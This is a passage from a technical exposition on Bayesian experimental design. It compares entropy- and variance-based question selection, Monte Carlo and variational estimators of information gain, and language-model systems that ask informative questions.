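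This guarantee does not hold for a discrete unknown, and the greedy rule can then fail even when the answers are reliable. Suppose an object is in one of four boxes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the questioner has two questions. The greedy rule first asks about the likeliest box, which gains a full bit. If the object is not there, the questioner has only one question left to separate three boxes. Overall, the questioner ends up unsure between two boxes a third of the time.

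A better plan starts by asking whether the object is in one of two boxes, the likeliest and one other. This gains only 0.92 bits, but either answer leaves two boxes, so the second question always finds the object. If the four boxes were four stretches of floor, with the probability spread evenly within each, the questioner could ask about sets that include only part of a stretch. Every question could then gain one bit, and the conflict would disappear.

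### Bisection and dyadic questions

Any plan that keeps p(A) equal to u* is optimal for entropy. Jedynak and colleagues describe two such plans. One is probabilistic bisection, in which the questioner always asks whether X lies below the point that has probability u* to its left. When u* is one half, this point is the median of the current belief. Horstein proposed this rule in 1963 for sending messages over a noisy channel.

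For a uniform target and 15% errors, a "yes" when asked whether X is in the left half moves the median from 0.5 to 0.294. If the questioner then asks whether X is below 0.294, a second "yes" lowers the entropy to −1.04 bits, while a "no" lowers it to only −0.52 bits. The average is −0.78 bits, consistent with the theorem, but the actual entropy depends on the answer received. In 50-question simulations by Jedynak and colleagues, the entropy under bisection varied widely around its average.

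The dyadic policy, which Jedynak and colleagues introduced, uses questions fixed in advance. For a uniform belief and u* = 1/2, the questioner asks about the left half, then about the first and third quarters together, then about every other eighth, and so on. With the n-th question, the questioner in effect asks for the n-th binary digit of X. Each new set contains half of every piece that the earlier questions created. The replies raise or lower the density of each piece as a whole, so the new set has probability one half whatever the earlier answers were.

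The questioner can therefore ask all the dyadic questions at once and do as well on average as with the best plan that reacts to each reply. With symmetric errors, the entropy also falls by exactly C after every reply, not just on average. The average effective length after N questions is at least 2^(−NC) times the initial one, and it equals this lower limit only if every sequence of replies leaves the same entropy. The dyadic policy reaches the limit with symmetric errors, while bisection generally ends with a larger average effective length.

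Jedynak and colleagues also show that the overall shape of the final belief is predictable. After ten dyadic questions there are 1,024 intervals, and the probability of each depends only on how many replies agree with it. With 15% errors, the one interval that agrees with all ten replies has a probability of 20%. The ten that conflict with one reply together have a probability of 35%, and the 45 that conflict with two have 28%. Searching these 56 intervals therefore gives an 82% chance of finding the target. The number of intervals at each probability is fixed in advance, and the replies determine only which intervals they are.

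To test the policy, Jedynak and colleagues hid a letter T in 1,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels and flipped each pixel with 10% probability. They used about half the images to estimate the noise and the rest for testing. Checking one position exactly was reliable but slow, so they first asked 16 quicker questions, one for each binary digit of the letter's row and column. The reply to each was the number of bright pixels in the set where that digit is 1, minus the number outside it. They modeled these replies as normally distributed and estimated a capacity of 0.23 bits. They then checked positions exactly, from most to least probable.

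An image has 65,536 positions, or 16 bits of entropy. The theorem predicts an average of 16 − 16 × 0.23 = 12.32 bits after the questions, and the observed average was 12.3. The program needed 2,021 exact checks on average (median 647), which made it about 15 times as fast as checking the positions in a fixed order. The agreement is encouraging because the noise model only approximated the replies, which were completely determined by the image.

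The same reasoning covers several people who answer independently with different known error rates. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* proves that their capacities add up, and that asking everyone at once gains as much information on average as asking them in turn. Simultaneous questions have to complement each other, though. For two people and a uniform belief on [0, 1], one good pair of sets is 1/8 to 5/8 and 3/8 to 7/8. The overlap, each part covered by only one set, and the uncovered remainder all have probability 1/4. If people charge for answers and the questioner can ask only one at a time, the best person to ask is the one with the highest capacity after the price, converted to bits, is subtracted.

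### Choosing among several alternatives

Pallone and colleagues extend the theorem to questions with more than two answers and to an unknown θ with several components. In their study of one person's tastes, θ lists the weights the person gives to the items' features. Let m be the number of items shown, Z the true favorite and Y the reply. Every question divides the possible values of θ into m regions, one for each item that could be the true favorite.

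They make three assumptions about the noise:

- The question and θ together determine the true favorite.
- Once the true favorite is fixed, the reply does not depend on anything else about θ or on earlier replies.
- Different true favorites lead to different distributions of replies.

Under these assumptions, someone who knows θ can predict the reply exactly as well as someone who knows only Z, so H(Y | θ) = H(Y | Z). Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives

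I(θ; Y) = I(Z; Y).

A reply therefore carries as much information about the whole list of weights as it does about the true answer to the question. Pallone and colleagues also express this as a sum:

h(θ | Y) = h(θ | Z) + H(Z | Y).

The entropy that remains after a noisy reply is the entropy that would remain after the true answer, plus the entropy of the true answer given the reply. For the left-half question, when 15% of replies are wrong, these are −1 bit and 0.61 bits, for a total of −0.39 bits.

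The gain again depends only on the probabilities u₁, …, uₘ that the questioner assigns to the possible true answers. Its maximum is the capacity, and entropy pursuit is optimal over any number of questions if the questioner can always find items whose probabilities achieve that maximum.

A condition from the information theorist Robert Gallager identifies these probabilities. At the optimum, the distribution of replies for each true answer with positive probability has a divergence of C from the average distribution of replies. If one answer had a larger divergence than the others, giving it more probability would increase the gain.

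Suppose a person choosing between two items always names the second when it is their favorite, but names the first only half of the time when that is their favorite. The question is most informative when the first item has a 0.4 probability of being the favorite. The person then names the first item 20% of the time and the second 80% on average. The divergence of the person's response distribution from this average is 0.32 bits whichever item is the favorite, and this is the channel's capacity.

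With three or more items, the best probability for one of them can be zero. Suppose that when the third item is the true favorite, the person picks one of the other two at random. The replies then look like a mixture of those for the first two items, and the questioner learns faster by offering only those two. Pallone and colleagues suggest checking for this before adopting a noise model, since a model that makes an alternative useless may be a poor basis for designing questions.

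The simplest case is symmetric noise, where the person names the true favorite with probability α and otherwise picks any of the m items at random. The best question makes all m items equally likely to be the favorite. For α = 0.7, the capacity is 0.39 bits with two items, 0.66 with three and 0.87 with four, so removing 10 bits of entropy takes 26, 16 or 12 questions. The capacity cannot exceed α log₂ m, the questioner's gain if the person admitted to each random pick. These figures assume α stays the same as the list grows. Pallone and colleagues caution that an item's position in a long list may influence the reply.

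### Which questions exist

A comparison of two items shows which side of a boundary θ lies on. The boundary is a line, plane or hyperplane that always passes through the origin, because the person prefers the first item when the weighted sum of the feature differences is positive. This limits the available probabilities.

If the belief about θ is normal and centered on zero, for instance, every such boundary divides it in half, which is ideal for symmetric noise. But for the person who misreports only the first item, the ideal probability is 0.4, and no pair of items provides it. The best available comparison gains 0.31 bits instead of 0.32.

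Whether a question with the best probabilities exists depends on the halfspace depth of the origin, a measure defined by the statistician John Tukey. This is the smallest probability δ on one side of any boundary through the origin. Rotating the boundary by half a turn from that position changes the probability on the same side continuously from δ to 1 − δ, so it takes every value in between. Pallone and colleagues conclude that a pair of items with the best probabilities exists exactly when the larger probability is at most 1 − δ. For three or more items, a suitable question exists if the largest probability is below 1 − δ, and none exists if it is above.

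Since δ is never more than one half, symmetric noise always satisfies the condition. When other noise does not, the questioner can still find questions that each reduce the entropy by at least a fixed amount. These results assume that the questioner can design items with any combination of features in some range.

### Why the argument fails for variance

For a yes/no question, let a be the average of X inside the set and b its average outside. After a reply, the posterior mean is a weighted average of a and b, in which the weight on a is the updated probability of the set. The expected reduction in variance, which equals the variance of the posterior mean, is therefore

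w(u) (a − b)²,

where w(u) is the variance of the updated probability. The factor w(u) depends only on u and the noise channel, as φ(u) does. With 15% errors and even odds, the updated probability is either 0.85 or 0.15, so w is 0.35², or 0.1225. But (a − b)² depends on where the probability lies.

After a "yes" to the left-half question, the bisection question (is X below 0.294?) and the dyadic question (is X in the first or third quarter?) each gain 0.39 bits. The bisection question reduces the variance by 0.0155 on average, but the dyadic question reduces it by only 0.0077, because the average of X inside the first and third quarters is closer to its average outside them.

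For variance, backward induction fails at the second step. With one question left, the lowest expected variance is Var(p) − G(p), where G(p) is the largest expected reduction available from the belief p. With two left, the questioner has to minimize the average of Var(p′) − G(p′), where p′ is the belief after the next reply. Unlike C, G(p′) depends on the set and the reply, so the questioner may do better with a question that reduces variance less now but allows a larger reduction later.

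Suppose X is equally likely to lie in any of four narrow bands, each 10 centimeters wide and centered at 0, 1, 2 and 10 meters, and the questioner can ask two yes-or-no questions, both answered reliably. The variance is 15.7 square meters. A questioner who greedily minimizes expected variance first asks whether X is in the band at 10 meters, which reduces the variance by 15.2 on average. If X is not there, the second question cannot always identify which of the other three bands contains X. The expected final variance with this strategy is 0.126. Asking first whether X is below 1.5 meters reduces the variance by only 7.6 on average, but the second question then identifies the band, and the final variance is 0.0008.

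Bisecting at the median would have given the better first question here, but asking about the left halves of all four bands also gains one bit and barely changes the variance.

### Noise that depends on the target, and limited questions

The theorem does not hold if errors become more common near the edge of the set. Suppose a pipe is buried somewhere along a one-meter trench, and a detector reports whether it lies to the left of a chosen point. The detector is wrong 5% of the time if the pipe is more than 10 centimeters from that point, and no better than a coin toss if the pipe is closer. The questioner tests the middle. The probability of "left" is one half under each of the following three beliefs, but the expected gain differs. It is 0.57 bits if the belief is uniform along the trench, 0.71 bits if the probability is split equally between the outer 10 centimeters at each end, and zero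 if it all lies within 10 centimeters of the middle.

*Collaborative 20 Questions* models human answerers with a smoother version of this noise, in which the error rate rises toward 50% as the estimate approaches the target. Their answers are therefore most helpful in the early questions. Because the gain from later questions depends on what the earlier ones have achieved, the constant C in the induction no longer exists.

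The greedy rule can also fail when the choice of questions is limited, as it did with the four boxes. A shop with a finite catalog, for example, may have no pair of items with even odds. But the upper limit of NC still holds for every plan, and a question with nearly the best odds gains almost as much as the best question. Pallone and colleagues prove that the shortfall from C is at most proportional to the squared distance between the available probabilities and the best ones. With 15% errors, a comparison with odds of 40 to 60 gains 0.376 bits, while an even one gains 0.390. If the catalog always offers a comparison at least as even as 40 to 60, 26 greedy questions gain at least 9.8 bits, and no plan can gain more than 10.1.

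### Several targets

*Probabilistic Group Testing under Sum Observations* considers k targets placed independently on a line according to the same density. The questioner picks a set and learns, without error, how many targets it contains. The reply has k + 1 possible values, so it gives at most log₂(k + 1) bits. Reaching that limit would require all the counts to be equally likely, but when the targets are independent, intermediate counts are more likely than extreme ones.

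Under the dyadic policy, each target has an even chance of being in the set, regardless of earlier replies. The expected gain from each question is therefore the entropy of the number of heads in k fair coin tosses. The paper proves that no other plan fixed in advance does better, and that this gain is at least half of log₂(k + 1). The dyadic policy thus reduces entropy at least half as much as the best adaptive plan, and the greedy rule does at least as well.

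The dyadic policy often does better than the guarantee. To remove 20 bits of entropy for each of 16 targets, it needs 106 questions, while no policy could do it in fewer than about 80. Finding the targets one at a time would take 320.

An example with two targets shows why the simple induction fails. Each dyadic question gains 1.5 bits, the entropy of the number of heads in two tosses. Suppose the replies show that exactly one target is in the left half and exactly one is in the first or third quarter. The targets must then occupy either the two outer quarters or the two inner ones, with equal probability. If the next question uses a set that covers 21% of each outer quarter and 79% of each inner one, the counts 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely and the question gains 1.58 bits. Some sequences of replies allow larger gains than others, so the questioner has to consider how each question affects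 the gains available later.

*Bayesian Multiple Target Localization* (Rajan, Han and colleagues, 2015) allows noise in the counts. The dyadic policy again reduces expected entropy by a fixed amount D per question, and no policy can reduce it by more than C per question, where C is the capacity of the counting channel. The dyadic policy therefore achieves at least D/C of the best possible reduction, a fraction that depends on the noise and the number of targets.

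### Unknown error rates

If the questioner does not know how often the answers are wrong, the error rate becomes a second unknown. *Collaborative 20 Questions* uses a joint belief about the target and the error rate, and shows that the largest expected gain from one person's answer is the average capacity under the current belief about the error rate. If the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, the average capacity is 0.45 bits. For the first question about a uniform target, 0.39 of these bits concern the target and 0.06 concern the error rate, which the questioner may not care about.

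*Blind collaborative 20 questions for target localization* (Sadler, Hero and Tsiligkaridis, 2014) simulates one answerer whose 30% error rate is unknown to the questioner. Over 400 questions, the average squared errors in the estimates of both the target and the error rate fell close to zero, so one person's answers can be enough to learn both.

Asking at the median is no longer always best, because replies can link the target's location to the person's reliability. If most replies have pointed left, either the target is on the left and the person is reliable, or it is on the right and the person is unreliable. Suppose these two cases are equally likely, with error rates of 5% and 45%. A question about the left half then has a 70% chance of a "yes" and gains 0.24 bits. A question about the leftmost 28% of the probability makes both replies equally likely and gains 0.36 bits.

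With one answerer, backward induction can still work for the joint entropy. The expected gain from each later question is the average capacity, and the questioner's current estimate of that average equals the expected value of their estimate after the next reply. The choice of the next question therefore doesn't change the total gain they should expect from later ones.

This stops being true when the questioner can choose whom to ask. *Collaborative 20 Questions* presents asking the person with the highest average capacity at each step as the optimal rule, but that rule is optimal only when there is a single question. Suppose Ann has a known error rate of 11%, which gives a capacity of 0.5 bits. Bob has a 40% chance of being always right and a 60% chance of answering at random, for an average capacity of 0.4 bits. With 100 questions, the rule always chooses Ann and gains 50 bits. A questioner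 who first asks Bob the same question ten times will almost certainly find out whether he is reliable. Asking Bob the other 90 questions if he is reliable, and Ann if he is not, gains about 63 bits on average.

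## Computing entropy, information gain and variance from samples

The theorems about noisy questions assume that the questioner can calculate the probability of any set under the current belief. When the belief's density is a step function on an interval, this takes simple arithmetic. In a model with dozens of parameters, Bayes' rule usually produces a posterior that nobody can integrate, so statisticians work with samples. A Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, for example, draws a few thousand values of θ, and the fraction that falls in each region is about equal to that region's posterior probability.

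Variance is easy to estimate from samples. The questioner averages the samples to get the mean, then averages their squared distances from it. With 1,000 independent samples from a normal posterior, the typical error is about 4.5% of the true variance for each component of θ, regardless of how many components there are.

Differential entropy is the average of −log p(θ), so the questioner needs the density at each sample as well as the samples themselves. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density is p(θ) p(y | θ) / p(y), and a sampler uses only the numerator. The denominator, the overall probability of the answers received, is an integral over every possible θ. Omitting it shifts the entropy by log p(y), which differs from one answer to another and so does not cancel when the questioner compares posteriors.

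### Estimating the density from distances

One remedy is to estimate the density from how tightly the samples cluster. In 1987, Kozachenko and Leonenko proposed using the distance from each sample to its nearest neighbor. *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances* (Berrett, Samworth and Yuan, 2016) studies the version that uses the k-th nearest neighbor.

Let ρ be the distance from a sample to its k-th nearest neighbor among the other n − 1, and let V be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The ball of radius ρ around the sample has volume Vρᵈ and contains k of the others, so the density there is about k/[(n − 1)Vρᵈ]. Averaging minus the logarithm of this density over all the samples gives an estimate of the differential entropy h. The exact formula replaces k with a slightly smaller number, 0.56 when k = 1, because the average of a logarithm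 differs from the logarithm of an average. In one dimension with 1,001 samples, a sample whose nearest neighbor is 0.0004 away has an estimated density of 0.56/(1,000 × 0.0008), or 0.70, and contributes 0.51 bits to the average.

The method works only if the density is roughly constant within each ball, which becomes unrealistic as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose 1,000 samples are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. A ball with a thousandth of the cube's volume has a radius of 0.0005 in one dimension, 0.018 in two and 0.46 in ten. In ten dimensions, a ball at the center of the cube covers almost the whole range of every variable.

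Berrett and colleagues show that for smooth densities in higher dimensions, the bias is typically proportional to (k/n)^(2/d). Halving the bias therefore takes 32 times as many samples in ten dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in twenty. The basic estimator typically achieves the best possible accuracy only in three dimensions or fewer. Combining estimates for several values of k can cancel the leading terms of the bias in any dimension, but this requires a smoother density as the number of dimensions grows.

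Some of this difficulty affects every method. If we know only that the density does not change too steeply, the best achievable worst-case error in one dimension shrinks like 1/√n, according to *On the consistency of the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimate* (Devroye and Györfi, 2021). In d dimensions it shrinks roughly like n to the power −1/(d + 1), so halving the error in ten dimensions takes about 2,000 times as many samples.

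Recent tests show the same pattern. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) uses nearest neighbors to estimate the divergence between two normal distributions. In four dimensions, the best version needed at least 5,000 samples to be reliable, and all versions became less stable as the number of dimensions grew. Ho, Park and Oh (2025), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Joint Entropy via Partitioned Sample-Spacing*, divide the space into cells and use the gaps between samples within each cell. In benchmarks with 10 to 40 dimensions, their method was more accurate than nearest neighbors and about as accurate as neural networks that need training. Their convergence proof requires far more samples than cells. Cutting each of 40 axes in two makes about a trillion cells, so the evidence that the method works in such high dimensions comes from the benchmarks.

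Even with a perfect entropy estimator, comparing 100 yes/no questions by the entropy of θ would require the questioner to compute 200 posteriors, one for each possible answer to each question.

### Using the entropy of the answers

Houlsby and colleagues avoid both problems. Since mutual information is symmetric, they write the gain as H(Y) − H(Y | θ) and calculate it from samples of the current belief. They call the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

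Suppose an audiologist wants to find a patient's hearing threshold θ, the level in decibels at which the patient detects a tone half the time. The probability that the patient reports hearing a tone of level x is 1/(1 + e^(−(x − θ)/4)). The audiologist has five posterior samples of θ and can play a tone at either 30 or 40 decibels.

| Sampled threshold (decibels) | Probability of "heard" at 30 | Probability of "heard" at 40 |
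|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 26 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 34 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Average probability | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Entropy of the average probability (bits) | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Average of the five entropies (bits) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The entropy of the average probability is an estimate of H(Y), and the average of the five separate entropies is an estimate of H(Y | θ). The 30-decibel tone is the better question because the sampled thresholds give more widely differing probabilities for the reply.

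This calculation does not use the density of θ. Each sample contributes only one number, the probability of a "yes", whether θ has one component or a thousand. The same samples can be used for every question, so comparing 100 yes-or-no questions requires samples from one posterior instead of 200.

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) states that when the number of possible answers is finite, the mean squared error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N samples, as it does for an ordinary average. Five samples are too few in practice. They also make the estimate slightly low on average, because entropy is concave and random errors in the average probability tend to lower its entropy. For the 30-decibel tone, this bias is about 0.06 bits with five samples and would be a hundredth of that with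 500.

The samples still have to represent the posterior well. Houlsby and colleagues tested this with a Gaussian process classifier, in which θ is a function and so has infinitely many dimensions. Approximating the entropy of a yes/no answer with a bell-shaped curve caused an error of only 0.2%. Approximating the posterior with a normal distribution caused an error of 7.5% with expectation propagation and 42% with the simpler Laplace method, which fits the normal distribution at the posterior's peak.

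### Nested Monte Carlo for numerical answers

If the reply is a number, H(Y) becomes a differential entropy, and the density of the reply is an average of p(y | θ) over every plausible θ. The usual way to estimate the gain is nested Monte Carlo, which has two loops. In the outer loop, a program draws a value θᵢ from the current belief and simulates a reply yᵢ. In the inner loop, it draws M new values θ′ⱼ and averages p(yᵢ | θ′ⱼ) to estimate the overall density p(yᵢ). After N rounds, the estimate is

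(1/N) Σᵢ { log p(yᵢ | θᵢ) − log[(1/M) Σⱼ p(yᵢ | θ′ⱼ)] }.

*Mean–Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2026) explains that the estimate is biased because it takes the logarithm of a sample average. Suppose p(y | θ) is 0.9 for half of the plausible values of θ and 0.1 for the other half. Then p(y) is 0.5, and its base-2 logarithm is −1. With one inner sample, the program gets 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, and the logarithm averages −1.74. With two, it averages −1.37. The average is too low because the logarithm falls more for underestimates than it rises for overestimates. Since the formula subtracts this logarithm, it overstates the gain, here by 0.74 bits with one inner sample and 0.37 with two. When the number of inner samples, M, is large, the bias is roughly proportional to 1/M.

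The program therefore has to divide its computation between reducing two sources of error. *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models* (2026) gives the mean squared error for N outer samples, with M inner samples each, as proportional to 1/N + 1/M². The 1/N term comes from the randomness of the outer loop, and the 1/M² term is the squared bias. For a total of T = NM evaluations, the error is smallest when N is proportional to T^(2/3) and M to T^(1/3). With a million evaluations, that could mean 10,000 outer samples with 100 inner samples each. The mean squared error then shrinks like T^(−2/3), so reducing the typical error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times as much for an ordinary average.

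### Faster estimates of the gain

Later methods need considerably less computation. Bartuska, Liu and Tempone (2026), in *Median randomized quasi-Monte Carlo for nested integration*, list how the computation grows as the permitted error ε shrinks.

| Method | Computation grows about as | Factor for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| Nested Monte Carlo | ε^(−3) | 1,000 |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | ε^(−2) | 100 |
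| Nested quasi-Monte Carlo, two versions | ε^(−10/9) and ε^(−1) | 13 and 10 |
| Multilevel quasi-Monte Carlo | ε^(−8/9) | 8 |

Multilevel methods take most of their samples with a short inner loop, then correct the result with a few samples that use a longer one. Quasi-Monte Carlo replaces random points with points that cover the space more evenly. The factors apply to small errors and leave out constants, so they do not show which method is fastest for a rough estimate. They also depend on how smooth the model is, and the logarithm causes problems wherever the density of the reply approaches zero.

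Bartuska and colleagues address this problem by drawing more points from the difficult regions and reweighting them. They also repeat the calculation with different random scramblings of the points and take the median of the results instead of the mean, because a few extreme results often cause most of the error. With enough smoothness, the error of the inner average then falls faster than any fixed power of the number of points. For the outer average, they prove a rate close to N^(−3/2) or better, compared with N^(−1/2) for random points. In their test on estimating information gain, the median version converged better than the version that uses the mean.

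In engineering, running the model often takes most of the computing time. Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*, reuse the outer samples in the inner loop, which divides the number of model runs by M. They leave out θᵢ when estimating p(yᵢ). Since yᵢ was generated from θᵢ, p(yᵢ | θᵢ) is usually high, and including it would make the estimated gain too low. It would also limit the estimate to at most log₂ N, or about 10 bits for 1,000 samples, because the average over N samples could never be less than p(yᵢ | θᵢ)/N.

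The remaining bias is upward, and Dinkel and colleagues found that it usually grows with the true gain. This exaggerates the lead of the better experiment, which helps when the goal is only to choose the best one. Their algorithm starts with small samples, discards experiments that are probably inferior and puts more effort into the rest. If the bias happened to be larger for an inferior experiment, however, the algorithm could discard the better one.

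### Bounds from an approximate posterior

Variational methods avoid the inner loop by fitting an approximation. Foster (2021), in *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design*, reports the first use of variational inference to estimate expected information gain. Let q(θ | y) be any guess at the posterior after the reply y. The average of −log q(θ | Y) exceeds the average posterior entropy by the average divergence of the true posterior from q, which cannot be negative. Therefore

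I(θ; Y) ≥ h(θ) + E[log q(θ | Y)].

A program simulates pairs of θ and y, then adjusts q to maximize the right-hand side. Pyro, a software library for probabilistic models, includes this method under the name Barber–Agakov.

In the earlier case of a normal prior and normal noise, each with variance 1, the true gain is 0.5 bits. If q can be any normal distribution whose mean is a multiple of the reading y, the best choice has mean y/2 and variance 0.5, and the bound equals the true gain. If q must be centered on y, the highest bound is zero. A low bound can mean either that the question is uninformative or that the approximation is poor, so a questioner who ranks questions by the bound may favor those whose posteriors are easy to approximate.

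Similarly, an approximation r(y) to the density of the reply gives an upper bound on the gain, E[log p(Y | θ) − log r(Y)]. In the example, the reply is normal with variance 2. If r has variance 4, the upper bound is 0.64 bits. When the two bounds are close, the questioner knows the gain accurately without computing it exactly.

Both bounds use the formula for at least one density. *NMINE* (2026) describes another, the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which needs only samples. A neural network T learns to give high scores to genuine pairs of θ and y and low scores to pairs matched at random. The bound is the average score of the genuine pairs minus log E[exp(T)] over the random pairs. The second term is again the logarithm of an average, so an estimate from a finite sample can exceed the true gain.

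### The same average for variance

The variance of a known posterior is much easier to estimate than its entropy. But evaluating a question requires averaging either measure over the possible replies, so variance loses much of this advantage.

For yes/no answers, computing the expected reduction in variance takes about as much work as computing the information gain, and uses the same samples and probabilities. In the hearing test, weighting each sampled threshold by its probability of producing the reply gives a posterior mean of 25.9 decibels if the patient hears the 30-decibel tone and 34.1 if not. The variance of this mean across the two replies is the expected reduction, about 17 squared decibels from an initial 46. For the 40-decibel tone, the reduction is about 9.

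For numerical answers, the program has to estimate a posterior mean for every simulated reply. It can use the same inner loop, weighting the samples by p(yᵢ | θ′ⱼ). This estimate is a ratio of two sample averages, so it is also biased when M is small.

The questioner can estimate the expected posterior variance by simulating many pairs of θ and y and fitting a function m(y) that predicts θ from the reply. For any m, the average of (θ − m(Y))² is at least the expected posterior variance, with equality when m is the posterior mean. This is the squared-error counterpart of the bound with q. In the normal example, predicting y gives an average squared error of 1, and predicting y/2 gives the correct value of 0.5. Variance has an advantage here because the questioner only needs to predict means. With 20 unknowns, predicting 20 means is enough to find the total of their variances, whereas the bound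 for information gain requires an approximate joint density in 20 dimensions. If the reply has only one or two dimensions, it is usually easier to compute the information gain from the density of the reply.

### Language models that choose questions

Most studies that use expected information gain to choose questions for a language model work with lists of hypotheses. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) have the model list possible targets in a game of 20 Questions, discard those that contradict earlier answers and estimate how each remaining target would answer each candidate question. They then calculate the gain as in the hearing test. In their example, the answer to whether an unknown celebrity is European has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the celebrity were known, so the gain is 0.80 bits. The answer to whether the celebrity prefers thrash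 metal to death metal has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but the gain is only 0.01 because the answer would be almost as uncertain if the celebrity were known.

The method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model for a question. A variant that measured uncertainty over the targets instead of the answers did worse. With GPT-4o and animals as targets, it succeeded in 70% of games, compared with 93% for the answer-based version. The variant also derived beliefs from the model differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the estimator. Choudhury and colleagues also tested film preferences, where each hypothesis was a paragraph describing a person's tastes.

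Hartmann and colleagues trained models to ask informative questions by including the estimated gain in the reward. This more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model. The trained model outperformed *BED-LLM* in two of four settings and cost less than a twenty-fifth as much to run. Their hypotheses are also lists. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) also uses lists for the hypotheses of its shopping assistant, which asks questions to find the product a customer wants.

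Two studies from late 2026 handle continuous unknowns by leaving the calculation to a separate program. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) simulate a person whose taste in films depends on eight hidden weights. A Bayesian program treats the weights as continuous and uses 64 posterior samples to estimate the gain from each of 190 possible comparisons of two films. An 8-billion-parameter language model then learns to imitate the program's questions and beliefs. After ten questions, the film the trained model recommended ranked on average 10% of the way down the person's list of unseen films, compared with 50% before training and 7% for the Bayesian program. The skill did not transfer to a type of task missing from the training.

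In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes equations for an unknown physical or chemical process. A numerical program fits their continuous parameters and chooses the experiment with the largest expected information gain about the equation and its parameters together. On four simulated benchmarks, this led to lower final prediction errors than the other language-model systems tested. On two of the benchmarks, Yuh and colleagues also compared this joint gain with the gain about the equation or the parameters alone, and with random experiments. Choosing by the joint gain gave the lowest final error on both, although the alternatives were nearly as accurate by the end on one. They also discuss a similar system by Kevin Murphy that replaces the information gain with a measure based on variance.

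## When low entropy leaves a large error

The entropy of a belief does not measure how far apart the remaining possibilities are. If we cut a density into pieces and slide them along the line without overlap, each height of the density still covers the same total length. The integral −∫ p log p therefore stays the same, but the variance can change enormously.

### Three questions worth one bit each

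Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and all answers are reliable. The questioner can ask whether X lies in the lower half, whether it lies in the middle half, or whether its tenth binary digit is 1. Every answer leaves X uniform on a set of total length one half, so each question lowers the differential entropy by exactly one bit.

By the law of total variance, the expected reduction in variance equals the variance of the posterior mean. This is 1/16 for the lower-half question and zero for the middle-half question, because neither answer to the latter moves the mean. A tenth digit of 1 adds 2⁻¹⁰ to X, so learning that digit moves the mean up or down by 2⁻¹¹. The expected reduction in variance is therefore 2⁻²², or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

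The n-th digit accounts for 1/4ⁿ⁺¹ of variance, and these amounts sum to the whole prior variance of 1/12. Nine reliable answers about nine different digits lower the entropy to −9 bits, whichever digits they are. The remaining variance is 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ if they are the first nine digits, but 0.0625 if they are the second to the tenth, because X could then still be in either of two places half a unit apart.

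### Two slivers at opposite ends

Suppose the questioner's belief puts half of the probability in each of two segments, 0.001 wide, at the two ends of the interval. The density is 500 over a total length of 0.002, so the entropy is log₂ 0.002, or −8.97 bits. The variance is 0.2495, about three times the 0.083 of the uniform distribution. Although the questioner has ruled out 99.8% of the interval, which lowers the entropy, they know less than they did at the start if knowledge is measured by variance.

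Nine questions that score very well by entropy can lead to almost exactly this belief. Suppose each question is only about how far X is from the middle of the interval, and each answer halves the range of possible distances. The first is the middle-half question. After nine reliable answers, X lies in one of two mirror-image stretches, each 1/1,024 wide, and the entropy has fallen by nine bits. But the posterior mean is 0.5 after every possible set of answers, so the expected variance is still 1/12. A tenth question, about whether X is in the lower half of the interval, would remove one more bit and nearly all of the variance.

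The same example supports the opposite view, that narrowing X to two slivers is real progress that variance does not reflect. The questioner now needs one more answer instead of ten to reach the same precision. Goring and colleagues also object to variance, because the mean of a two-peaked density can fall where the density is very low or zero. For the slivers, the mean is 0.5, where X cannot be. The range within one standard deviation of the mean runs from 0.0005 to 0.9995, and the density is zero across almost all of it.

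Whether entropy or variance is the better measure depends on what the questioner has to do next. Someone who can dig in two places needs to dig up only 0.002 of the trench. Someone who must name a single point will have a mean squared error of 0.25 if they name the middle and 0.5 if they name one end, but naming one end will be almost exactly right half of the time. The average absolute error is about 0.5 for either choice.

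Goring and colleagues focus mainly on people who want the most likely value. They cite a proof that, in general, no loss function makes the mode the best report, and conclude that measures derived from losses are poorly suited to this purpose. The objection is weaker for a questioner who can state a tolerance. If the questioner loses one point whenever their report is off by more than 0.001, the best report for the slivers is a point near one of the ends.

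Their own averaged measure, based on the smallest regions that hold given shares of the probability, is no more sensitive to distance than entropy. They show that on a bounded range it is a linear function of the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, with locations in place of people and density in place of income. The measure therefore depends on how unevenly the density is distributed, but not on how far apart the high-density locations are.

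### A lower limit on squared error

Although entropy does not determine the error, it does set a minimum. Let p be any density with mean μ and variance σ², and let q be the normal density with the same mean and variance. Since −ln q(x) = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (x − μ)²/(2σ²), averaging over p gives

−∫ p ln q = ½ ln(2πσ²) + ½ = ½ ln(2πeσ²).

The left side also equals the entropy of p plus the divergence D(p‖q), which cannot be negative. The entropy is therefore at most the right side, which is the entropy of the normal density. With h in bits, rearranging gives

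σ² ≥ 2^(2h)/(2πe).

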